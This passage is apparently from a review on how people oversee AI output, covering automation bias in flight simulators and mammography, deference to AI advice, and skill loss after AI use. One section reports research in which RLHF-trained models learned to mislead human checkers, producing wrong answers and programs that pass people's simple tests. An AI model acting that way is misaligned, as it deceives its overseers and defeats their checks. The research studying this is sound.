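The explanation cut the time people took by more than half without lowering their overall accuracy. But when it was wrong, they did worse than chance. They spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on those with right ones, which suggests that the wrong ones didn't make them suspicious. Many said the explanation was convincing because it quoted the passages, even when the quotes or the reasoning were wrong.

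The explanation and the passages drew on the same material, so the drop from 54% to 35% must come from how ChatGPT used it, unless the groups happened to differ. ChatGPT both selected the evidence and gave a verdict, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed to the drop. With 16 people in each group and ChatGPT wrong on 22% of the claims, the figures for wrong explanations are based on only about 70 judgements per group.

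Later research has found the same tendency. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies, two of them from 2025, in which explanations made people agree with an AI more often whether or not it was right. Links to sources let people check for themselves. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), some studies have found that explanations and links reduce over-reliance, although few people actively inspect the evidence behind them. An agent's summary that cites lines of code could likewise reassure an engineer who never opens the file.

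### Training on what checkers accept

AI companies often use reward models, which learn from people's ratings, to train other models. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. If raters overlook certain errors, this training could reward answers that only look right.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared how well people judged a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer about a long story. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, and they could run it and write their own tests.

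After training, people approved more answers, but the answers were barely more likely to be correct. For story questions, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one version of the training and from 47% to 70% with the other. For programs, it rose from 30% to 48%.

The students put slightly more effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending 558 seconds on average, compared with 540 before training, and writing slightly more tests. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a student wrote, but afterwards some wrong programs passed all three to five of a student's tests. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so students relied more on testing.

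Wen and colleagues found in a pilot study that people mostly write simple tests, so they used the two simplest tests for each problem as a stand-in for human approval and rewarded the model for passing them. The students chose their own tests without any list from the AI, but they chose the kind the model had been trained to pass.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code behind this experiment and found serious problems. The training program had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question, and the program that scored the answers never received the story. A model trained this way could hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

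When they fixed these problems in one of the two story settings and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They report that Wen and colleagues defend the missing information as realistic, since human evaluators often can't read everything.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with people or retrain the programming model, though they found that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short. Their criticism therefore does not overturn the findings that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models and that the students did so despite putting in at least as much effort. But it is uncertain how often normal training produces models like these. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on feedback from users.

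## Deferring to the AI's answer

An overseer who checks an AI's work may reach a different answer and have to choose between the two. She may also have no answer of her own, because the AI raised no concern and she never looked. Psychologists study both cases as automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. It covers errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice without checking it or despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, in which she misses a problem because the machine did not flag it.

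In the online shop, the engineer makes the first error if the agent tells her that a failing test is out of date and she deletes it without reading it. She makes the second if the agent's list of possible problems leaves out invoicing and she assumes invoicing is fine.

### Students in a flight simulator

Psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA in the 1990s as airliners were becoming more automated, ran some of the first experiments on these errors. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes one in which 80 students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also watched a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone.

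Half the students had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right. Over 100 events, the aid was correct on 88, failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for six. The table shows the average number of correct responses. The figure of 6.0 is derived from the others by subtraction.

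| What the aid did | Events | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| Failed to announce the event | 6 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| All events | 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

The aid improved the total because it helped so much with routine events. But on the 12 events where it failed, students with the aid responded correctly to 47%, versus 99% for students without it. The aid alone would have scored 88%, so the students supervising it added less than one correct response per 100 events. Someone who always chose correctly between the aid and an unaided student would have scored almost 100%.

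Only one student with the aid ignored all six wrong instructions, and 23% followed every one. On average, these students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

In a second experiment, 144 students flew alone or in pairs, and the pairs made about as many errors as the students flying alone. Teaching students about the two errors reduced how many of the six wrong instructions they followed, from 3.8 after ordinary training to 2.6. It did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed. A student who distrusts instructions can check each one as it appears, but when the aid misses an event, nothing on the screen prompts her to check.

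### Where the attention goes

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, attributes such errors to how people divide their attention. It reports that people become complacent about automation when they have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. The flight simulator fits this description, because the joystick needed constant attention and the gauges only an occasional glance. However, students with the aid were not significantly better at following the target, so it is unclear what they did with any attention they saved.

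An engineer who starts a second agent while she reviews the first one's work has a competing task. She might then never open the file that contains evidence against that work, open it but dismiss the evidence, or read the evidence without taking it in. An interface that forces her to open the file before she approves the change prevents only the first of these failures.

### Cancers the computer did not mark

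Evidence from professionals comes from mammography, the use of X-rays to look for breast cancer, where computer aids have long marked suspicious areas on the images. *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) studied a system whose marks were only meant to draw attention. The person reading the films still had to judge what she saw, and she was told to study them in the usual way before looking at the marks.

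Twenty British film readers used a computer aid to examine 60 sets of mammograms, 30 of which showed cancer. The researchers chose cases in which the aid missed 20 of the 30 cancers, marking either nothing or the wrong area. All 20 readers had taken part in an earlier trial, where the aid missed only about 30% of cancers. This time the readers identified 52% of the cancers, and did especially badly on those the aid had not marked.

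The cancers might simply have been hard to see, so the researchers showed the same films to 19 other readers without the aid. These readers found significantly more cancers, and the difference was largest for the ones the aid had missed. The researchers did not assign readers to the groups at random, but the group with the aid included 12 radiologists and the other group only six. A difference in qualifications would probably have favoured the group with the aid, which did worse.

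A later study also recorded where readers looked. According to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, the share of cancers the median reader found dropped from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that nothing was there. Readers also looked at these cancers less often and for less time. This supports the attention explanation, since readers who had examined the cancer and then deferred to the AI would have looked at it for about as long as usual.

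An AI aid can still help overall even if readers do 32 percentage points worse on the cancers it misses. Suppose it misses 10 of every 100 cancers. Readers will then miss about three that they would have found without it, and the aid makes up for this if it raises detection of the other 90 by about four percentage points. Both sets of researchers studied cases the AI got wrong, so their results show how well readers catch its errors but not how many cancers a clinic would find.

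### Wrong ratings and experience

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, tested the other error, following wrong advice. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. They also saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

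| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestions were correct, but the most experienced readers were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to be right when the AI was wrong. A hospital that tested its staff only on cases the AI got right would have concluded that experience made no difference.

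The falls of up to 60 points exaggerate the harm, because they compare wrong suggestions with right ones. Some readers would have misjudged the images even without a suggestion. Measuring how many correct ratings were lost because of the AI would require a comparison with readers who saw no suggestions.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares how nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, with and without an AI that sometimes marked harmless features. Inexperienced readers judged the scans that the AI falsely marked to be unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

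The groups were small, but experience might plausibly protect people better here because a mark on a scan shows the reader exactly where to look, and an expert can recognise a harmless vessel. A rating for a whole image gives her less to examine, and if the AI doesn't mark a cancer, she has no prompt to look for it. Experienced engineers may likewise be good at rejecting an agent's false alarms, but that is little evidence that they would notice a problem it never raised.

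A changed rating does not always mean that the radiologist deferred to the AI. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked trainee radiologists why they had revised their judgements after seeing an AI's output. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A change in confidence alone doesn't affect accuracy on that case, but a more confident radiologist is less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

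### The same mistake with a different label

An AI's advice might persuade people because of what it contains or because it comes from an AI. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment, published in June 2026, that separates the two. More than 1,300 Greek teachers saw a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong grade. Each was told, at random, that either another teacher or an AI had assigned it. When the grade was too generous, teachers corrected it about equally often in both cases. When it was too harsh, they were much less likely to correct it if they thought it came from an AI.

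Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, suggests that people see strictness in an AI as a sign of competence. Teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. If engineers react the same way, an agent that criticises code harshly may get less scrutiny than one that praises it, and its harshness could make the rest of its review seem thorough.

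### Checking figures in company reports

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment on checking AI output. The researchers asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports, though the researchers had written the figures themselves. Each person saw ten tables and accepted or rejected the figure for each. Only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those had a wrong figure.

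Half the participants had to type the correct figure whenever they rejected one. This extra work led them to reject fewer figures, so they accepted more of the wrong ones but also more of the correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for people who didn't have to type anything, and a fuller statistical analysis found no difference. The extra step seems to have made people more reluctant to object without making them worse at telling correct figures from wrong ones.

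That reluctance could still matter for an overseer. If approving an agent's change takes one click and rejecting it takes a written explanation, a company will hear fewer objections, both correct and mistaken. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much worse a missed fault is than a false alarm.

A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of participants made no meaningful difference, perhaps because it was small and few could win it. It also didn't matter whether the AI's first three figures were all correct or all wrong. Some participants had reported their attitudes to AI in a survey a week earlier, and these attitudes were the best predictor of performance. Sceptics accepted fewer of the AI's wrong figures and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more of its correct ones.

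Sceptics' advantage in accuracy depends partly on how many errors there are to find. Suppose a sceptic catches 8 percentage points more of the wrong figures than an enthusiast does, but wrongly rejects 5 points more of the correct ones. If four of seven figures are wrong, her accuracy is about 2.4 points higher than the enthusiast's. If only 5% are wrong, her accuracy is about 4.4 points lower. She still catches more of the AI's errors, but her employer might see only the unnecessary objections.

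The kind of error mattered more than anything the researchers varied. People caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of figures that appeared in the table but broke a rule about what should count, such as a rule that the figure must cover the whole company. A person can check for the first two kinds of error by comparing the figure with the table, but to catch the third she has to ask whether it is the right figure to use, which is a matter of framing.

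But deference is probably not the main cause of that low figure. In one table, the AI's number was correct but seemed wrong to anyone who didn't know the details of emissions accounting, and only 21% of people accepted it. The rest were willing to overrule the AI but didn't know enough to do it well. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so we can't tell from their results how many errors the AI's answers caused.

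### Experts who noticed errors but kept their scores

In a smaller experiment, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, first had 12 experts with teaching experience score 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The experts then saw an AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed and could revise their own scores. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with ones at least two points higher or lower, and 26 of these planted errors were suitable for analysis.

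The experts clearly disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 55% of the four-point errors but only 29% of the two-point errors. Like the Greek teachers, they were less likely to object when the AI was too harsh (40%) than when it was too generous (51%), though this comparison is based on few items.

The experts rarely changed their own scores, revising 21% of them where the AI had a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Of the revisions after a planted error, 17% moved towards the false score, or about 11 of 312 judgements. The experts missed more than half of the AI's errors but adopted hardly any of them. This is a good result for a school that uses the experts' own scores, but much less reassuring for a company that relies on experts to report when its AI is wrong.

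Scoring the videos beforehand may have protected the experts. The AI also helped them. On scores the researchers had not altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's assessment, although some of the improvement may have come from judging the same video twice. In a video about cell division, all 12 experts at first accepted a false statement about when DNA is copied. The AI pointed out the mistake, and an expert who refused to be influenced by the AI would have missed the correction.

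### When following the AI is reasonable

Some researchers describe people's reliance on AI answers as anchoring, in which a final judgement stays too close to the first value seen. In the original demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a rigged wheel that stopped at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%. The wheel was unrelated to the question, so any influence it had was a mistake.

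Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, argues that the label “anchoring bias” is misleading here because an AI's answer is related to the question. He examines two experiments that Rastogi and colleagues published in 2022, in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a class. The researchers told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice examples that confirmed it. In the first experiment, they reversed eight of the AI's 36 predictions in the main task, which left it 58% accurate. Workers disagreed with the reversed predictions more often when they had 25 seconds to decide than when they had 10.

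In the second experiment, people who worked without the AI did better on the cases it got wrong than people who had it. Rastogi and colleagues saw this as harm from anchoring. Collins points out that people who had the AI did better on the cases it got right, and that overall performance was about the same. He argues that following advice is not a bias when the experimenters have said it is 85% accurate and practice has confirmed this. The workers could have avoided losing accuracy on the AI's errors only by ignoring it on exactly those cases, which they had no way to identify.

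Suppose a reviewer is right on 65 of 100 two-choice questions, the AI is right on 85, and their errors are independent. On average they disagree on 39.5 questions, and the AI is right on 29.75 of those, or about 75%. If the reviewer knows nothing else about a question, she should accept the AI's answer whenever they disagree. Doing so raises her accuracy from 65% to 85%, but she corrects none of the AI's 15 errors.

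In practice, human and AI errors tend to overlap, which strengthens the case for deferring. Shi and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.41 between unassisted people and an AI model. At that correlation, the AI would be right in about 89% of disagreements.

But the reviewer usually knows which questions she finds easy, as well as her average accuracy. Suppose she is right 95% of the time on 25 easy questions and 55% of the time on the other 75, which still averages 65%. When two independent judges disagree on a two-choice question, the judge who is more accurate on that kind of question is more likely to be right. She should therefore overrule the AI on the easy questions and follow it on the rest.

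| What the reviewer does | Her accuracy | AI errors she corrects, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Always keeps her own answer | 65% | 9.75 |
| Always follows the AI | 85% | 0 |
| Overrules it only on her easy questions | 87.5% | 3.6 |

The last policy gives the best decisions, but it removes almost two thirds of the corrections she would have made by herself. Her correction rate can therefore fall without her becoming careless or irrational, but the drop still means she is a weaker check on the AI.

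### Two different jobs

Collins goes further and argues that people usually adjust AI advice too much. He reanalysed data from an earlier forecasting experiment and found that people who could change ten of a statistical model's forecasts made them less accurate on average. He also cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 370 results from 106 studies. In those studies, people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone, except on creative tasks, where the combination more often did better.

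When the AI is more accurate than the person, these findings are a good argument for letting the AI decide. They do not show that people contribute nothing as overseers, because studies of joint accuracy score only the final answer to each question and do not separately count faults that only the person noticed.

Some deference is unreasonable. The students in the flight simulator knew that the gauges were always right, so when a gauge contradicted the aid, their only good reason to follow the aid was to save themselves the effort of looking. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review, cites research in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after being told that the system was unreliable. The Greek teachers' behaviour is also hard to justify as trust in an accurate source, because such trust should have applied equally to generous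 and harsh grades.

Deferring to an AI because of its track record also requires someone to notice when that record is out of date. Rastogi's workers still believed the AI was 85% accurate when it no longer was, and an engineer could easily make the same mistake after her agent is updated or she moves to an unfamiliar kind of project.

Even a fairly weak reviewer can do this if she keeps her own answers. Suppose the accuracy of the AI in the calculation falls to 60%. A reviewer who is right on 65% of questions and doesn't defer will then disagree with it on 47 of every 100, up from 39.5. Over several hundred questions, that increase would be easy to notice, even if she couldn't tell which of the AI's answers were wrong. A reviewer who always defers will agree with the AI on all 100, both before and after the decline.

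## What remains when the AI is taken away

A reviewer who forms her own answers can notice when an AI gets worse, but only if working with the AI hasn't already changed how she forms them. Even after the AI is taken away, she might repeat its mistakes, keep seeing the work in its categories, or have lost some of the skill she needs to judge alone.

An engineer who finds fewer bugs on a day when her agent is down may simply lack a useful tool, like an accountant without a calculator. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* that such a drop does not show that the tool has changed her. Comparing her results with her earlier ones would not settle this either, because people also change through practice.

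### Repeating the AI's mistakes

The clearest evidence comes from *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), in which people diagnosed a made-up disease, "Lindsay Syndrome", from images of tissue with dark and light cells. Half the participants learned that samples with more dark cells than light were positive, and the other half learned the reverse. The samples ranged from 20% to 80% dark cells.

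Some participants also saw a label above each image, supposedly from an AI, that read "positive" or "negative". The label was right for every mixture except the one with 40% dark cells, which is negative under the first rule but was always labeled positive. In the first experiment, 169 students classified 60 samples, including ten with 40% dark cells. Students with the AI got 2.2 of those ten wrong on average, compared with 0.7 for students without it.

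In the next two experiments, people who had used the AI then classified more samples without it. The table gives the share of critical samples they got wrong.

| Experiment | With the AI | Afterwards, without it | People who had not used the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second (199 people, 60 samples with the AI) | 35% | 18% | 5% |
| Third (197 people, 40 samples with the AI) | 37% | 33% | 7% |

On the other samples, both groups made almost no mistakes. In the second experiment, a little under half of the extra errors linked to the AI remained after it was taken away, compared with nearly nine tenths in the third. It is unclear why a larger share remained in the third experiment, especially since people in it had seen fewer of the AI's suggestions.

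Many participants knew that the AI made mistakes. In the second experiment, 58% of those who used the AI said they had detected some, and in the third, 81% of all participants said the same. These figures don't show whether the people who noticed the errors also repeated them.

Vicente and Matute considered two explanations. People might need time to start looking carefully again after relying on the labels, and their errors should then fade. Or they might have learned a new rule from the AI's examples. To tell these apart, the researchers included samples that were exactly half dark and half light, which the original rule does not cover and the AI had never labelled. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI put 58% of these samples in the category its error would suggest, compared with 43% for people who had not. In the third, the figures were 74% and 53%.

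This favours the second explanation. The participants classified samples as if the line between negative and positive lay below 40% dark cells rather than at 50%. Someone who draws the line there will get the critical samples wrong, call the evenly mixed ones positive and get the rest right. The AI never stated this rule, but people could infer it from the labels. They had adopted part of a framing, the definition of a positive sample, from a series of verdicts.

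Medical training did not prevent this. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Vicente and others gave medical trainees a similar task. After the AI was removed, trainees who had used it misclassified 26% of the critical samples, compared with 1% for those who had not. They made slightly fewer errors on the remaining samples (about 0% compared with 2%). A shifted line could also explain this, because it would lie further from the samples that really are positive. A hospital that measured accuracy only on the remaining samples would have concluded that using the AI had improved the trainees' judgment.

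Practice without the AI didn't protect people either. In the third experiment, half the participants first classified 40 samples alone and got 7% of the critical ones wrong. Once they started using the AI, their error rate rose to 37%, the same as for people who had used it from the start. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that warnings help somewhat, but warned participants still made more errors than people who had no AI.

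That paper also cites a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians' decisions changed after they repeatedly saw an AI model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively worked out the model's criteria. Similarly, if the engineer's agent never lists invoicing among the things a change might affect, she could start leaving it out of her own lists after seeing 50 of the agent's. The tissue experiments make this plausible, though their participants learned from wrong labels and she would have to learn from a missing item.

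### How a small bias grows

A line can also shift gradually, and the AI may have learned its bias from people. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but 50 participants called 53% of them sad. The researchers then trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it called 65% of new sets sad. Because the answers were inconsistent, the program could predict them better by favouring the more common one.

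A new group of 50 people judged 300 sets. They answered each one, saw the program's answer and could then change their own. Before seeing the program's answer, they called 51% of the sets sad in the first block of 50 and 61% in the last block. A comparison group that saw other people's answers instead of the program's showed no such drift.

These people had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, so they could not have copied it, but they had learned from its earlier answers. Similarly, an engineer who reads the code before the agent's summary avoids the influence of that summary, but the hundreds she has read before still influence her.

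Part of the drift came from knowing that the source was an AI. When the researchers told people that the program's answers came from another person, their share of sad answers rose only from 51% to 55%. The rest of the drift came from the program's answers being more strongly biased than people's.

People can become more accurate in the same way. In another experiment, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. After they worked with an algorithm that was always correct, the average error in their own estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. With an algorithm that guessed about 25 points too high, their own estimates rose by two points. By Glickman and Sharot's measures, the two algorithms influenced people equally, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more. Overseers' own reports are therefore a poor measure of how much an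 AI has affected them.

In the experiments with faces and dots, the AI was still giving answers between participants' judgements. Glickman and Sharot say that nobody has yet tested whether the bias they observed lasts.

### Taking on the AI's view of a subject

An AI can also change what people expect to see. In Glickman and Sharot's third main experiment, people looked at photographs of six individuals and chose the one they thought most likely to be a financial manager. They then saw pictures of financial managers made by Stable Diffusion, an AI image generator. White men appeared in 85% of these pictures. People chose a white man 32% of the time before seeing them and 38% afterwards. Those who saw abstract patterns instead chose a white man 28% of the time before and 27% afterwards. The AI pictures came with no advice and appeared for only a second and a half at a time.

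This test came straight after the pictures, but changes of belief can last much longer. In a 2026 experiment by Corbett and Tangen, 375 people who held a strong misconception about psychology either discussed it with an AI, read a textbook passage that refuted it or had a neutral conversation with the AI. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the results. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who had discussed the misconception believed it 37 points less than the neutral group immediately afterwards, and 21 points less two months later. About half of the narrowing in this gap was because the neutral group also came to doubt the misconception.

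A single conversation can therefore still matter after two months. But the textbook passage had a lasting effect too, 27 points at first and 13 later, so much of the change came from reading a good argument and had little to do with AI. The AI was also correct and trying to change people's minds. By contrast, an agent that lists risks rarely argues that its list is complete, and the engineer may not notice that she has adopted a view.

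*Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a 2026 paper on AI and self-assessment, describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people who had worked with a highly confident AI remained more confident in their own judgements after it was gone. Feedback on their answers reduced this effect but did not remove it. An overseer who became more confident in this way might stop checking sooner, even if she had learned nothing false about the work.

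### When the AI's help did not last

The Behavioural Insights Team, a research consultancy, tested whether the effects of good AI advice last once the AI is taken away, and found no sign that they do. In its study *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States answered questions designed to trigger common reasoning errors. Some had no help, some could consult a language model, and others saw its advice by default.

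One question concerned a club that had paid for a hotel room and was then offered a better one for free. Without AI, people were 29 percentage points more likely to keep the original booking if the non-refundable payment was large than if it was small. When AI advice was shown by default, the difference was 16 points. But the advice made people more likely to be swayed by a pointless option in a magazine's price list, which was meant to make the most expensive subscription look like a bargain.

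BIT then removed the AI and posed two similar problems, one about a cinema ticket for a film with bad reviews and one about gym memberships. The groups did not differ significantly on either, so BIT found no lasting effect from the AI's help with the first error or its harm on the second.

This is weak evidence against carry-over. The median participant finished the whole survey in seven and a half minutes and had seen advice on only one earlier problem of each type. Many people also dropped out of the groups with AI. In the group without it, 94% finished, compared with 70% of those who saw advice by default and 65% of those whose AI encouraged them to reflect. The people who stayed may have differed from those who left. The pointless option also had no effect on the group without AI in the first test, which made that comparison a poor baseline for measuring whether an effect lasted.

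The result is also compatible with the tissue experiments. In those, participants saw the AI make the same error ten times and were then shown the same kind of image again, whereas BIT's participants had to recognise that a cinema ticket posed the same problem as a hotel room. People may pick up a repeated pattern easily but seldom apply a single piece of advice in a new setting. If so, an engineer who reviews similar changes every day would be at more risk than one whose work varies.

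*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, a 2026 paper that classifies such influences, gives an example closer to oversight. A manager uses AI rankings to review job applicants, lets the rankings shape what the team expects, and over time adopts the AI's criteria as her own. The example is hypothetical, and the paper includes no experiment that follows such a manager.

### Losing the skill to judge alone

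Even an AI that makes no systematic errors could weaken an overseer by leaving her less to do. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. During the exam, AI systems can draw a box around a suspected polyp, a growth that may turn into cancer.

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. Doctors then used it for some patients but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, the type of polyp that most often becomes cancerous, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later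 patients rather than 145.

The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average. If their skill really declined within three months, long experience offers little protection against such a decline.

However, the study was observational, and other things may have changed along with the AI. Zhou notes that the paper does not make clear how patients came to be examined without AI in the second period, or how long doctors spent looking. The patients differed too. The later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, which should have raised the detection rate and makes the result more striking. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change, and doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight after, too few to compare.

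In their letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer another interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who can rely on an AI to spot polyps may practise spotting them less and pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that this is harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI fails or misleads them. Those skills matter most for an overseer. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant only to generate hypotheses.

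### A trial that found no loss

A later Norwegian trial, which shares an author with the Polish study, found no lasting decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

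| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's detection rate changed significantly from before they used the AI to after it was taken away. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

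Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the timing explains the disagreement. The Polish doctors examined some patients without AI during a period when they were using it for others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. The loss might therefore disappear once people stop using AI altogether. That would reassure a hospital that gives up its AI, but an engineer who reviews one change without her agent and the next with it is in the same position as the Polish doctors.

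The studies differ in other ways that could matter. The Norwegian measure left out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which may be the easiest to miss. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have come to depend on it. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period. Inexperienced doctors normally improve over time, and the trial had no group that never used AI, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill.

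A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' detection without AI did not decline after they began using it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, calls the result reassuring, but Pedersen and colleagues point out that learning over such a long period could have hidden a decline in this study too. Evidence remains limited across medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on whether clinicians retain their skills only in the Polish study.

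### Better results with the AI, the same without it

An experiment by Bastani and colleagues in high-school mathematics shows that work done with AI can hide what people can do alone. Classes practised with an ordinary chatbot, with a chatbot set up as a tutor, or without AI. Minutes later, they all took an exam on similar problems without AI. In the reanalysis by Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, the tutor raised practice scores by 36 points out of 100 but made no detectable difference to exam scores.

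The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 14 points and appeared to lower exam scores by 5. However, only 44 classrooms provided data, and with a correction for this small number, the effect on the exam could have been anything from a loss of 12 points to a gain of about 2. The experiment is better evidence that the gains disappeared than that the chatbot did harm. AI practice can also have lasting benefits. Lira and colleagues, cited in the same paper, found that people wrote better unaided after practising with AI.

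*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) tested how well people told true information from false before, during and after conversations with an AI, at the start and again after two and four weeks. The AI corrected their mistakes during the conversations, but their accuracy on new items without it declined steadily over the four weeks. Boredom with the task might produce a similar decline. Still, four weeks of corrections did not teach people to spot false information themselves.

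### Nobody here spent weeks with AI-made breakdowns

The table shows how much contact with AI people had in the main studies and when the researchers tested them without it.

| Study | Contact with the AI | Test without it |
|---|---|---|
| Vicente and Matute, tissue samples | 40 or 60 samples | Straight afterwards |
| Glickman and Sharot, financial managers | Brief pictures in one session | Straight afterwards |
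| BIT, errors of reasoning | Five problems in a short survey | End of the same survey |
| Corbett and Tangen, misconceptions | One conversation | Up to two months later |
| *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* | Conversations over four weeks | During the same sessions |
| Budzyń and colleagues, Polish colonoscopies | Up to three months of routine use | On other patients in the same months |
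| Pedersen and colleagues, Norwegian colonoscopies | 69 to 312 examinations per doctor | After the AI period ended |

These studies cannot show whether someone who reads an agent's lists every day gradually loses the ability to notice what a list omits, because none of them compared overseers who had worked from an AI's breakdowns for weeks with overseers who had made their own.

The short experiments can't fill this gap, because nobody knows whether a bias from 40 samples would be gone by the next morning or would grow over months of repetition. An engineer also gets feedback that the participants did not. If customers complain about wrong invoices, she will probably think of invoicing next time, but she learns nothing from omissions that never come to light.

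The colonoscopy studies lasted longer but tested a different skill. The AI marked places on a screen, and the doctor always had to answer the same question, whether there was a polyp. An agent that breaks down a task also decides which questions the engineer asks. She could become worse at choosing which files to open, even if she remained excellent at finding faults in the ones she opened.

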